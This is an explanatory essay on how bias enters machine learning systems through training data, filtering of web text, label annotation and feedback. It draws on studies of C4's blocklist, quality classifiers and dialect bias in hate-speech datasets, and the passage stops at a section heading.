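# How bias enters machine learning through data, questions and feedback

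## What does "bias" mean here, and where can it enter?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic distortion in a computer system's outputs, relative to a stated standard such as the truth, the intended goal or equal treatment. A biased system repeatedly errs in the same way on the same kind of case, while a system whose errors follow no pattern is just inaccurate. The systems discussed here are products of machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use them to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and the same methods produce search rankings and chatbots. Because programmers don't write the rules themselves, they usually don't write in the bias either, so finding its source means looking at how the rules came about.

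### Learning as a search

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan model through the steps. The bank's team first chooses whose records to collect and what to note about each person, such as income, occupation and past debts. They pick one recorded fact as the target variable, the measurable quantity that the model must predict. Here it might be whether the person paid back an earlier loan. Each borrower's actual outcome, repaid or not, is the label on that example. Out of a thousand past borrowers, the team might use 600 as training data, 100 to compare candidate models, and 300 for a final test. They also choose a loss function, a formula that assigns a number to each wrong prediction.

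Then the algorithm searches. A model is a rule that turns inputs into predictions, and there is an enormous supply of possible rules, because every setting of the model's internal numbers gives a slightly different one. Training means changing those numbers to bring down the average loss on the training data:

L(f) = (1/n) × [ J(f(x₁), y₁) + J(f(x₂), y₂) + … + J(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here n is the number of training examples, 600 for the bank. For the first borrower, x₁ is everything the bank recorded except the answer, and y₁ is that answer, called the label. The candidate rule is f, so f(x₁) is its prediction for that borrower. The loss function J compares the prediction with the label and returns a penalty. The simplest J gives 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. With that J, the average loss L(f) is the share of predictions that are wrong. If one rule gets 60 of the 600 borrowers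 wrong and another gets 48 wrong, their average losses are 0.10 and 0.08, and the algorithm keeps the second.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the same framework, expresses this quantity as an expected loss over P̂, the distribution of the training data. The search uses only P̂, not P, the distribution of cases in the real world.

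The formula doesn't account for whether the labels are true, whether next year's applicants will resemble the 600, or whether the 48 mistakes fall mostly on one kind of borrower. Somebody has to settle these questions separately, but the search will run even if nobody does.

### One word, several meanings

Suresh and Guttag call "bias" "a heavily overloaded term" but keep it mainly because it is widely used. In statistics, an estimate is biased when its average differs from the true value, like a kitchen scale that adds 20 grams to everything. This kind of bias need not harm anyone, and a person who knows about the extra 20 grams can subtract them.

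Inductive bias is a learning algorithm's built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Learning is impossible without it. Suppose the bank records only whether each applicant has a job, owns a home and has an old debt, which makes eight kinds of applicant. The training data cover six of the eight, and within each of those six, either everyone repaid or everyone defaulted. There are four ways to fill in the two missing answers, so four different rules fit the data perfectly, each with an average loss of zero. For either missing kind, two of the rules predict repayment and two predict default, so the data give no reason to prefer either prediction. The algorithm needs an inductive bias to choose between them, such as a preference for the simplest rule.

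The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without such preferences can't generalize beyond its examples. Montañez, Hayase and colleagues gave the argument a general mathematical form in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019). They treat learning as a search through a finite set of candidates, some of which are good. They define an algorithm's bias toward the good candidates as its average chance of picking one, minus the chance of picking one at random. In the bank's case one rule of the four is right, so random picking succeeds a quarter of the time. Suppose the algorithm's preference for simplicity gives it a 70% chance of picking one particular rule and a 10% chance of picking each of the others. Its bias is then +0.45 toward the first rule and −0.15 toward each of the other three, which adds up to zero. Montañez and colleagues proved that the sum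 over all possible targets of a given size is always zero, so an algorithm that does better than random picking on some targets must do worse on others.

They also proved that an algorithm with zero bias toward the right answer does exactly as well as random picking, which is hopeless in realistic searches. If one rule in a thousand is good, at most 0.2% of the datasets such an algorithm might receive can give it a 50% chance per try of finding that rule.

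Critics have objected that theorems of this kind average over every conceivable problem, while real problems are a small and orderly subset. Montañez and colleagues reply that their bounds hold for any chosen set of problems. That seems right, though the theorems don't show which bias to choose. They do show that a learning algorithm with no bias can do no better than guessing.

Prejudice is an attitude that people hold. A manager, for example, may think less of women's work than of men's. A model has no such attitude, but it may well be trained with that manager's ratings as its labels. Unfair outcomes concern what happens to people, whatever anyone's attitude was. Suresh and Guttag borrow a distinction between allocative harm, where a system withholds something like a loan or a job from certain people, and representational harm, where it stigmatizes or stereotypes them. Prejudice and unfair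 outcomes can easily occur separately. A bank whose staff have no prejudice can end up with a model that turns down creditworthy people from one district, and a prejudiced rater does no damage through the model if nobody uses the rater's scores.

### Biased compared with what?

In *Algorithmic bias*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define bias as systematic deviation from some norm or standard, and they deliberately leave the standard open. Their example is the kind of model that universities build to predict which students will succeed. The model is statistically biased if its predictions differ systematically from the record of past students, and morally biased if they depend illegitimately on a student's gender. A model can be biased by one standard but not the other, and correcting a moral bias may well make its predictions deviate from the record. The same code can even be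 unbiased at one university and biased at another.

Fazelpour and Danks argue that an algorithm can be biased even though it is mathematics, because developers almost always tune a model to do well on some measure of success, and choosing the measure already means ranking some kinds of performance above others. The loss function in the formula above is one such choice.

Whether image search results seem biased depends on the standard used to judge them. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google images for a long list of jobs in July 2013, paid people to label the gender of those pictured, and compared the shares with US labor statistics. According to *Who's a CEO* (2015), a University of Washington news release on the study, 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" were women. Women made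 up 27% of actual US chief executives, so by that standard the results showed far too few. Suresh and Guttag cite a different figure, that women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, in 2018. The share in the pictures is more than double that figure, but far below an even split. The years don't match, and running a giant corporation isn't the same job as running just any firm, but the choice of standard still determines whether the pictures show too many women or too few.

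(CEO was an unusually bad case, incidentally. For nearly half of the 45 occupations in the final comparison the pictures came within five percentage points of the labor statistics. In a job with equal numbers of men and women, about 45% of the pictures would show women.)

Suppose the search engine fixed the error and showed women in exactly 27% of the pictures. Some people would still object to what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias, which arises when the world as it is, or was, leads a model to harmful or unwanted results even though the data are perfectly measured and sampled. Their 2021 version illustrates it with word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text to represent the meanings of words. In these embeddings, "nurse" is strongly associated with words for women and "engineer" with words for men, and embeddings trained on text from a particular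 decade carry that decade's associations. These associations can appear even when the text is a faithful sample of what people wrote.

One argument for letting the model pass such things on is that a model ought to describe the world as it is. People who look something up generally want to know how things stand. An operator who departs from the record has to choose another figure without guidance from the record, and people disagree in good faith about what that figure should be. Another argument, which tends to get less attention, is that a faithful model is useful evidence. Fazelpour and Danks mention researchers who treat bias in a model as a signal of inequalities that nobody had noticed, and a model that someone has already corrected gives no such signal.

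The opposing answer is that people act on a model's outputs, so an accurate description of past inequality can help to prolong it. At a university where racism holds minority students back, an accurate model will predict a lower chance of success for the next minority applicant. Fazelpour and Danks point out that this prediction reflects the racist system in which past students had to work, not anything intrinsic to the applicant. If the admissions office uses the prediction to turn minority applicants away, it penalizes them for the university's own failings.

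The harm from pictures is less direct, but Kay and colleagues tried to measure it. They asked participants what share of the workers in various jobs were women, waited two weeks, showed them image search results with an altered gender balance, and asked again. The altered results had a weight of about 7% in the second estimate, so going from no women on the page to half women would move the average viewer's estimate by about three and a half percentage points. Participants answered right after seeing the results, and the study didn't test whether such effects build up over years, an idea that comes from research on television. The evidence supports a small but real effect on what people believe.

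The researchers described three options for a search engine: exaggerate the stereotype, match reality or balance the genders. They declined to pick one, and each has a drawback. Their participants rated results more highly when the pictures fitted the stereotype, so a balanced page might look worse to users, at least at first. Suresh and Guttag note that Google later raised the share of women in its results for "CEO".

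Much of this dispute is about what the output is for. An economist who wants to know how many chief executives are women needs an accurate record. But an employer who ranks applicants by their resemblance to past chief executives needs a justification beyond the accuracy of that record, and more data won't provide one.

### Two engineers and one remedy

Historical bias would remain even with perfect data, though many other distortions would not. Suresh and Guttag open the 2019 version of their paper with two invented cases that show why collecting more data does not fix every kind of bias.

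An engineer is building a smile detector, a program that decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling. She notices that it misses smiles on women more often than on men, so she collects more images of women until she has as many of them as of men, and the detector gets better at women's faces. Her co-worker is using a dataset of job candidates, with ratings that people gave them, to build a model that predicts who is suitable. His model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He tries the same fix and collects many more records of women, but the model's behavior doesn't change.

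The formula for average loss explains the difference. The smile detector's labels were fine, since almost anyone can tell whether a face is smiling, but it had too few examples of women. Misreading women's faces therefore raised a rule's average loss only slightly. Each new image of a woman added another term to the sum, so a rule then had to do well on women to keep its average loss down.

In the hiring data the fault lay in the labels. The ratings were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an ability that nobody could measure directly. If the raters gave women one point out of ten less than equally able men, the gap would be about one point whether the data held a hundred records of women or ten thousand. The model would only estimate it more precisely from the larger sample, and the rule with the lowest average loss would reproduce it. More data would not make the ratings a better proxy,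 because the error depends on the group. It would have helped if the raters had merely been careless, since random errors average out in a large enough sample, as Suresh and Guttag note.

This thought experiment shows that the two faults differ, but not how common either one is. In 2021 Suresh and Guttag replaced the smile detector with a model that detects heart attacks from hospital records. The model misses more heart attacks in women until a researcher adds more female patients to the data. The smile detector is arguably the clearer example, because hospital labels can also be wrong. Suresh and Guttag cite gender gaps in the diagnosis of conditions that involve pain.

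### Where bias can get in

Bias can enter through the data, as it did with the smile detector, whose training examples didn't cover the people it would have to judge. It can also enter through the question a model is built to answer. The hiring model's builder wanted to know who could do the job but in effect asked whom the raters liked. The learning algorithm is another source, because its inductive bias determines which rule it picks when several fit the data equally well, and its loss function determines how heavily each kind of mistake is penalized. Bias can also come from feedback once a model is in use. People lend or refuse to lend on its advice, click on its results, or give its answers a thumbs-up, and those reactions often become training data for the next round.

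Suresh and Guttag cut the process more finely, by the stage at which the trouble starts. Their 2019 version has six sources of harm:

- **Historical bias:** the world itself is unequal in a way the model ought not to pass on.
- **Representation bias:** the sample has too few examples of some of the people the model will serve.
- **Measurement bias:** the features or labels are poor proxies, or their quality differs between groups.
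- **Aggregation bias:** one model covers groups for whom the same inputs mean different things.
- **Evaluation bias:** the test data or the performance measures don't suit the population and purpose the model is for.
- **Deployment bias:** people use or interpret the outputs in ways that don't fit the problem the model was meant to solve.

A single system can have several of these at once. Separating them is useful because each remedy assumes something about the rest of the process. Collecting more examples, as both engineers did, assumes that the labels are acceptable, while changing the labels assumes that the sample is acceptable.

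The 2021 version adds a seventh source, learning bias, for modeling choices that widen performance gaps between different kinds of examples. For instance, shrinking a model to run on a cheaper device can reduce its accuracy mainly on rare cases, because a model with little capacity retains the frequent patterns. Suresh and Guttag describe the whole process as a cycle in which models influence decisions and those decisions change the world that the next dataset describes, and neither version lists feedback as a separate source.

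## How does the choice of what to collect skew a dataset?

Datasets are built from the records people leave, and some people leave far more than others. Suresh and Guttag point out that a team gathering data through a smartphone app will get few older or poorer people, because fewer of them own smartphones. A hospital has test results only for patients whose doctors thought the case serious enough to test. A bank never learns whether the people it refused loans would have repaid them. Records also go out of date, and a dataset that described Boston well thirty years ago probably won't describe it well today.

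The team then chooses which records to copy, and it usually discards part of what it copies. For language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of text, the usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked up where 175,000 pages from one collection based on that archive were hosted. Just over half were on servers in the United States. For every 10,000 pages on American servers there were 340 on Indian ones, 6 on Pakistani ones and 3 on Nigerian ones, though all three countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The count probably exaggerates the gap, since a newspaper in Lagos may well rent a server abroad.

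The sources that developers consider especially good are narrower still. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) note in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that women and rural people have long been underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors. Developers also favor a set of web pages that Reddit users recommended to one another. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In an open copy of that set, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and British and American news outlets supply the most.

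### Skewed samples and small ones

Selection bias is a systematic difference between a sample and the population it is meant to represent. In the notation of the average loss, the training distribution P̂ differs from the real distribution P. Selection bias often occurs with representation bias, a shortage of examples from some group, but Suresh and Guttag point out that even a proportional sample can have too few examples of a small group.

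Suppose 5% of the bank's customers belong to a minority group, so that a proportional sample of 600 past borrowers contains 30 of them. If 80% of borrowers in both groups repay, the bank can estimate the majority's repayment rate from 570 people to within about 3 percentage points (the usual 95% margin of error). For the minority, the margin is about 14 points, so the estimate could easily come out at 70% or 90%. The larger margin comes from having only 30 people, not from a mistake in selecting them, and splitting them further by income or occupation makes the estimates even less precise.

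The obvious fix is to collect records on 270 more minority borrowers, which reduces the margin of error to about 4.5 points. This technically creates selection bias, because the minority now makes up 34% of the file but only 5% of the customers. That is acceptable as long as the bank corrects the proportions before using the file to estimate anything about its customers as a whole.

### Bridegrooms in chain mail

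ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs first released in 2009, became a standard training set for image-recognition programs. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, identified the country of origin for some of its 14 million images. About 45% of those came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. They also identified the country of origin for roughly 2 million of the about 9 million images in Open Images, a newer collection. Of these, 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe.

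The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures online from their own communities that fitted certain labels. This proved hard for some labels, such as a baseball infielder or Captain America. The researchers ran two publicly available classifiers, one trained on each collection. Both gave the correct label "bridegroom" much lower scores on the Hyderabad pictures than on the collections' own test images. The ImageNet classifier often mistook the bridegrooms for chain mail armor. When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture the classifier had relied on most, the maps highlighted the face in every case they looked at, which suggests that the wedding clothes were not the main reason for the error.

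A second test used photographs from a wider range of countries. The Open Images classifier gave American and Australian bridegrooms consistently high scores, while scores for Ethiopian and Pakistani bridegrooms were spread over the whole range. For some other labels, scores hardly differed between countries.

Shankar and colleagues didn't retrain the classifiers on a balanced collection, so their tests don't prove that geography caused the errors, though it is by far the most likely explanation. The tools used to find the test pictures also relied partly on image classifiers, so they may have missed the pictures that classifiers handle worst.

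These results are now dated, since they concern classifiers from 2017. Later work has also examined the automatic filters that select pictures for a collection. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) cites a study from the same year in which Hong and colleagues found that one widely used kind of filter for captioned images excludes data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

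### A list of bad words

Filters matter even more for text, because developers discard most of what they copy from the web. Google engineers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's pages for April 2019. Their program dropped lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English. It also dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist. If the only filter is a looser language check, 1.1 billion pages remain from that month, compared with 365 million in the finished C4. The blocklist accounts for about 30 million of the missing pages.

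According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, engineers at the stock-photo company Shutterstock had written the list, of just over 400 words, to clean up the suggestions in a search box. It is sensible enough for that purpose, since failing to suggest "sex" does little harm. The same rule is far cruder when it deletes whole pages. Like C4's filter, the adult-content filter in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) starts from a borrowed list, in this case one of websites that schools use to control internet access.

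Developers have good reasons to filter data, since few would want a model to learn from hate speech or sexually explicit material. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found a significant amount of both in Common Crawl, even after filtering.

Dodge and colleagues examined what the C4 blocklist had removed by sorting 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless.

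They then used a program trained on 60 million tweets combined with census data to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages tagged as African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. ("He be driving" describes something he does regularly.) The blocklist had removed 32% of the pages tagged as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those tagged as White-aligned English.

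The 42% depends heavily on the program's probability estimates. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read C4 texts that the same program had tagged. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the program gave a 50% to 60% probability of being African American English, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which may well trip a blocklist more often than ordinary writing. The true removal rate could therefore be lower. But a separate program detects 17 of the dialect's grammatical constructions, such as "He at home" without the "is", and all 17 were less frequent after the blocklist was applied. It is therefore fairly certain that the blocklist removes African American English disproportionately, though the size of the effect is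 less clear.

### What a filter does to a small group

A filter changes the mix of a dataset when it removes some kinds of documents more often than others. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents, 5% of them about a minority group, and a filter removes 40% of the documents about that group and 5% of the rest. The group's share of the collection falls from 5% to about 3.2%.

| | Before | Removed | After |
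|---|---|---|---|
| About the minority | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Everything else | 950,000 | 47,500 | 902,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 67,500 | 932,500 |
| Minority's share | 5.0% | 29.6% | 3.2% |

The general formula is

share after = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

where p is the minority's share before filtering, a is the fraction of its documents that the filter removes, and b is the fraction of all other documents that it removes. If a and b are equal, the share stays at p, so even a filter that removed 40% of everything would leave the minority at 5%.

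An operator who looks only at the total sees a loss of 6.75%, which seems like ordinary cleaning. For comparison, C4's blocklist removed about 7.6% of the pages that reached it. If a second filter then removed documents at the same two rates, the group filtered at the higher rate would make up 18,000 of the remaining 875,375 documents, or 2.1%. Real filters overlap, so the second usually finds less to remove. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but they acknowledge that developers combine filters in practice.

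The example also shows the difference between the two kinds of bias. The fall from 5% to 3.2% is selection bias, but 30,000 documents may still be enough to learn from. If the collection had started with 1,000 documents instead of a million, the same filter would have left only 30, which may be too few.

### Writing that resembles Wikipedia

Unlike a blocklist, which removes only what somebody thought to list, a quality classifier scores every page. Developers train it to distinguish text they consider good from a random sample of the web. It then scores each new page by its resemblance to the good text, and the developers keep the pages with high scores. For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, the good text came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended.

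Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are all the same kind of writing, but they come from very different places, which census data describe. Among the 968 schools with enough data, average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas.

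Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree. Together, the school and neighborhood characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, other things being equal, which doesn't quite fit a simple explanation based on privilege. An article's subject mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

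The scores were a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Articles from factually unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, some for quality and some for language, on a much larger set of 10.3 million websites with an "about" page where the owners describe themselves. When their copy of GPT-3's filter was set to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it discarded 33% of those by home inspectors. When it was set to keep only the top tenth, it kept 38% of those by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on average, though the relationship was weak. The researchers had expected the filters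 to score the polished pages of organizations higher than those of individuals, but found the reverse. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores. Language detectors, however, tended to give Asian websites low scores. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because many Eastern Asian pages mix English with another language.

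Topic affected most quality scores more than geography did. Much of the social skew seems to arise because different people write about different topics, and the good examples cover only some of those.

Newer filters learn from other examples. The popular DCLM classifier learned from machine-written assistant conversations and top-voted answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, a language model graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to copy the grades. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. The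 average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tried, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten documents passed a cutoff that the originals had clearly failed. The rewriting surely introduced some errors, but errors are unlikely to make a page more educational.

Developers keep using such filters because models trained on the filtered text do better on tests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the gain to the junk that the filters remove, since the text they keep doesn't particularly resemble the good examples. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a report on an Arabic language model, accepts that filtering loses a little useful text but judges that the benefits easily outweigh the loss. The practice was still in use in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which describes sorting web text into quality tiers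 and giving the tiers different weights in training.

However, better test scores are weaker evidence for a filter than they seem. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the DCLM classifier ranks every question from two standard tests of language models among the top 5% of documents. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, any test questions that have leaked onto the web become about 20 times as common in the training data. Some of the improvement in scores may then come from the model having seen the answers.

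### What recent audits found

Deas and colleagues measured how much African American English appears in 12 large text collections. Its share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, and in FineWeb-Edu, which they used as a baseline, it was 0.0009%. They also tested 16 automatic filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English. Yet most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation in the dialect higher than tweets and song lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, and the researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

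Different filters can also skew a collection in opposite directions. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web text that mentioned identifiable people. The Shutterstock word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while a quality classifier modeled on the Reddit-recommended pages removed 33.1% and 44.6%, respectively. Some of the word list's gap reflects what it was meant to catch, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed by the word lists and toxicity filters was pornographic actor. The paper also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers no longer disclose their filters in enough detail for anyone to repeat this test.

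A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four filters on 72,659 sentences. The word list flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 76.8% and 48.5%. The audit has a selection problem of its own, because it included only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Its figures therefore don't give the chance that an ordinary sentence about a woman gets removed, which is surely far lower. Two students who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That sample deliberately included many cases on which the filters disagreed, so the 88.5% doesn't apply to filtered text in general.

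There is less evidence on how a skewed collection affects the model. Dodge and colleagues asked a model trained partly on C4 to choose between pairs of ethnic groups in loaded questions, and it favored "Jewish" and disfavored "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The two patterns match, but the researchers say they haven't shown that one caused the other. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) summarizes audits in which models linked tweets in African American English with less prestigious jobs and with crime. Those audits didn't trace the behavior to filtering either.

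### Collecting more data

More data helps when the examples are sound but too few, as with the bank's 30 borrowers or the women in the smile detector's data. The new examples have to come from the underrepresented group. In the invented collection, crawling ten times as much of the web and applying the same filter would yield 300,000 documents about the minority, but their share would still be 3.2%. To restore the 5%, the developer would need 17,500 more documents about the minority after filtering. Since the filter removes 40% of such documents, the developer would have to find about 29,200. Fixing the filter would take less work, though a looser filter would also let through more abuse of the minority.

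Collecting more data from the same sources can also make a false picture more convincing. Deas and colleagues' readers found features of African American English in some C4 texts. They judged that 51% of those texts were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of that 51% didn't seem to be written by a human, and some of the rest came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A developer who gathers ten times as much of this material also gets ten times as much imitation. Having native speakers help choose the sources, as the researchers recommend, would do more good.

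Some authors would rather be left out of a dataset, as Lucy and colleagues point out. Gururangan and colleagues didn't ask the students whose articles they copied, many of them minors, and for that reason they neither trained a model on the articles nor released them. They also warn that recording authors' demographic details on a large scale, which a developer would have to do to balance a collection, amounts to surveillance. Even people who would gain from better coverage may not want chatbots to imitate their dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. Such a chatbot would still need data on a dialect to understand it.

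Minority customers are also more likely to lose their privacy. Suppose the bank has 12,000 customers, 600 of them from the minority. To get its 300 minority records, it must take the files of half the minority customers, but it needs the files of only one in twenty majority customers to get its 570 majority records.

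## How do labels pick up the views of the people who write them?

Each example a team collects needs a label. Some labels are already in the records, such as whether a borrower repaid. The rest come from annotators, the people (or now often AI models) who look at each example and choose a label. Whether a tweet is offensive depends partly on who is reading it, so an annotator's own view can become the label. The model then learns to reproduce that view, as the hiring model did with its raters' scores.

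### Building an annotation task

In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) built a set of tweets labeled as hateful or not. Fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful, so they used classifiers trained on older datasets to find likely candidates. They wrote guidelines, broke the judgment into smaller questions, and asked annotators to highlight the hateful words and their target. In a trial on 4,668 tweets, annotators wrongly marked many tweets about pornography as hateful, so the researchers revised the guidelines and collected labels for another 4,999 tweets. Three crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, judged each tweet on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the labels cost about $5,000 in all.

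Views can enter the labels at every step. Guidelines contain the researchers' definition, and in this case the researchers overruled the crowdworkers on pornography, perhaps rightly. Sample answers in the instructions show annotators what the team has in mind. Recruitment determines whose reactions become labels. Finally, most teams combine the answers to each example by a vote or an average, which hides the views of outnumbered annotators.

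### Copying the examples

The effect of sample answers is most visible when annotators write text instead of ticking a box. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that test how well a program understands language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with an average of about eight samples. The most common word pattern in each dataset's samples appeared, on average, in 73% of those samples and about 61% of the finished questions. In one dataset about the duration of events, all three samples contained "how long", as did 88% of the finished questions.

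For two of the datasets, the researchers compared questions written with and without samples, and the pattern was much rarer without samples. This suggests that people don't use "how long" only because it is the natural way to ask.

This copying also distorts tests, because the test questions usually come from the same crowdworkers. Parmar and colleagues scored models by F1, which is highest when a model gives everything in the right answer and nothing else. A small language model trained only on questions that fitted the pattern averaged 55.9 out of 100 on test questions that also fitted it and 42.2 on the others. The gap was smaller with the full training data, when the same model averaged 56.4 and 52.4 and a larger one averaged 54.8 and 53.4. Even the larger model is tiny by current standards, so today's gap may well be smaller, but there is no similar reason to expect people to copy less.

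### One tweet, two sets of instructions

Annotators' views matter more directly when they label offensive language. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used sets of tweets labeled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the program that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. Tweets that were more likely to be in African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

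These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong, since neither set was a random sample of tweets. The team behind the smaller set, for instance, had started from a list of hate-speech terms. So Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each set and checked how it treated tweets that the annotators had *not* called offensive. The first classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second flagged 26% and 4.5% as "abusive". These are errors by the annotators' own standard, so the classifiers worsened the distortion in the labels.

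The researchers also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their own race. The first classifier rated tweets by African Americans as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white people. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison assumes neither group's tweets are really more offensive on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same pattern with classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data, so one team's instructions are unlikely to be the cause.

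In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can just mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a score of 95% and the second 6%.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether the labels would change if annotators knew more about a tweet's author. They collected five judgments of each of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could be offensive to anyone, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those encouraged to consider race. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average was 0.55 in the first group and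 0.44 in each of the other two.

The text was identical for all three groups, so it can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show which labels were right. Three quarters of the crowdworkers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such hints can reinforce annotators' prejudices instead of curbing them.

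### Whose reactions?

An obvious remedy is to recruit a more varied group, but it matters how its members differ. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) recruited 641 Americans, of whom 13% were Black, 85% white, 29% conservative and 59% liberal. Each participant rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless-looking posts in African American English, and five contained swearwords but attacked nobody. The participants also answered questions measuring seven attitudes, including racist beliefs (denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities), support for free speech, and traditionalism.

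Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so this one attitude accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. Participants who believed more strongly that hate speech harms people rated the same posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. For the posts with swearwords, traditionalism had a correlation of 0.25 with ratings of offensiveness.

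The well-known result for African American English is much weaker than many people assume. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) repeats the finding that people with more racist beliefs rate the dialect as more toxic. But the correlation was with how racist participants found the posts, and at 0.09 it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. No attitude correlated significantly with how offensive they found the posts. A second study, with 173 participants and 571 posts, found that conservatives rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist, but many of those posts also contained vulgar words or slurs.

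Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts. With only about 83 Black participants, the first study could easily have missed a small difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that recruiting by race alone would fix the 2019 problem. Many African Americans don't use the dialect, and many other people understand it. Recruiting people familiar with the dialect seems better, though neither study measured familiarity directly.

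Sap and colleagues mention hate-speech datasets whose makers chose crowdworkers for their liberal views. This probably improves the detection of racist posts, but it also puts one political outlook into the labels, and people who use these datasets ought to know that.

### What a vote does to a shared error

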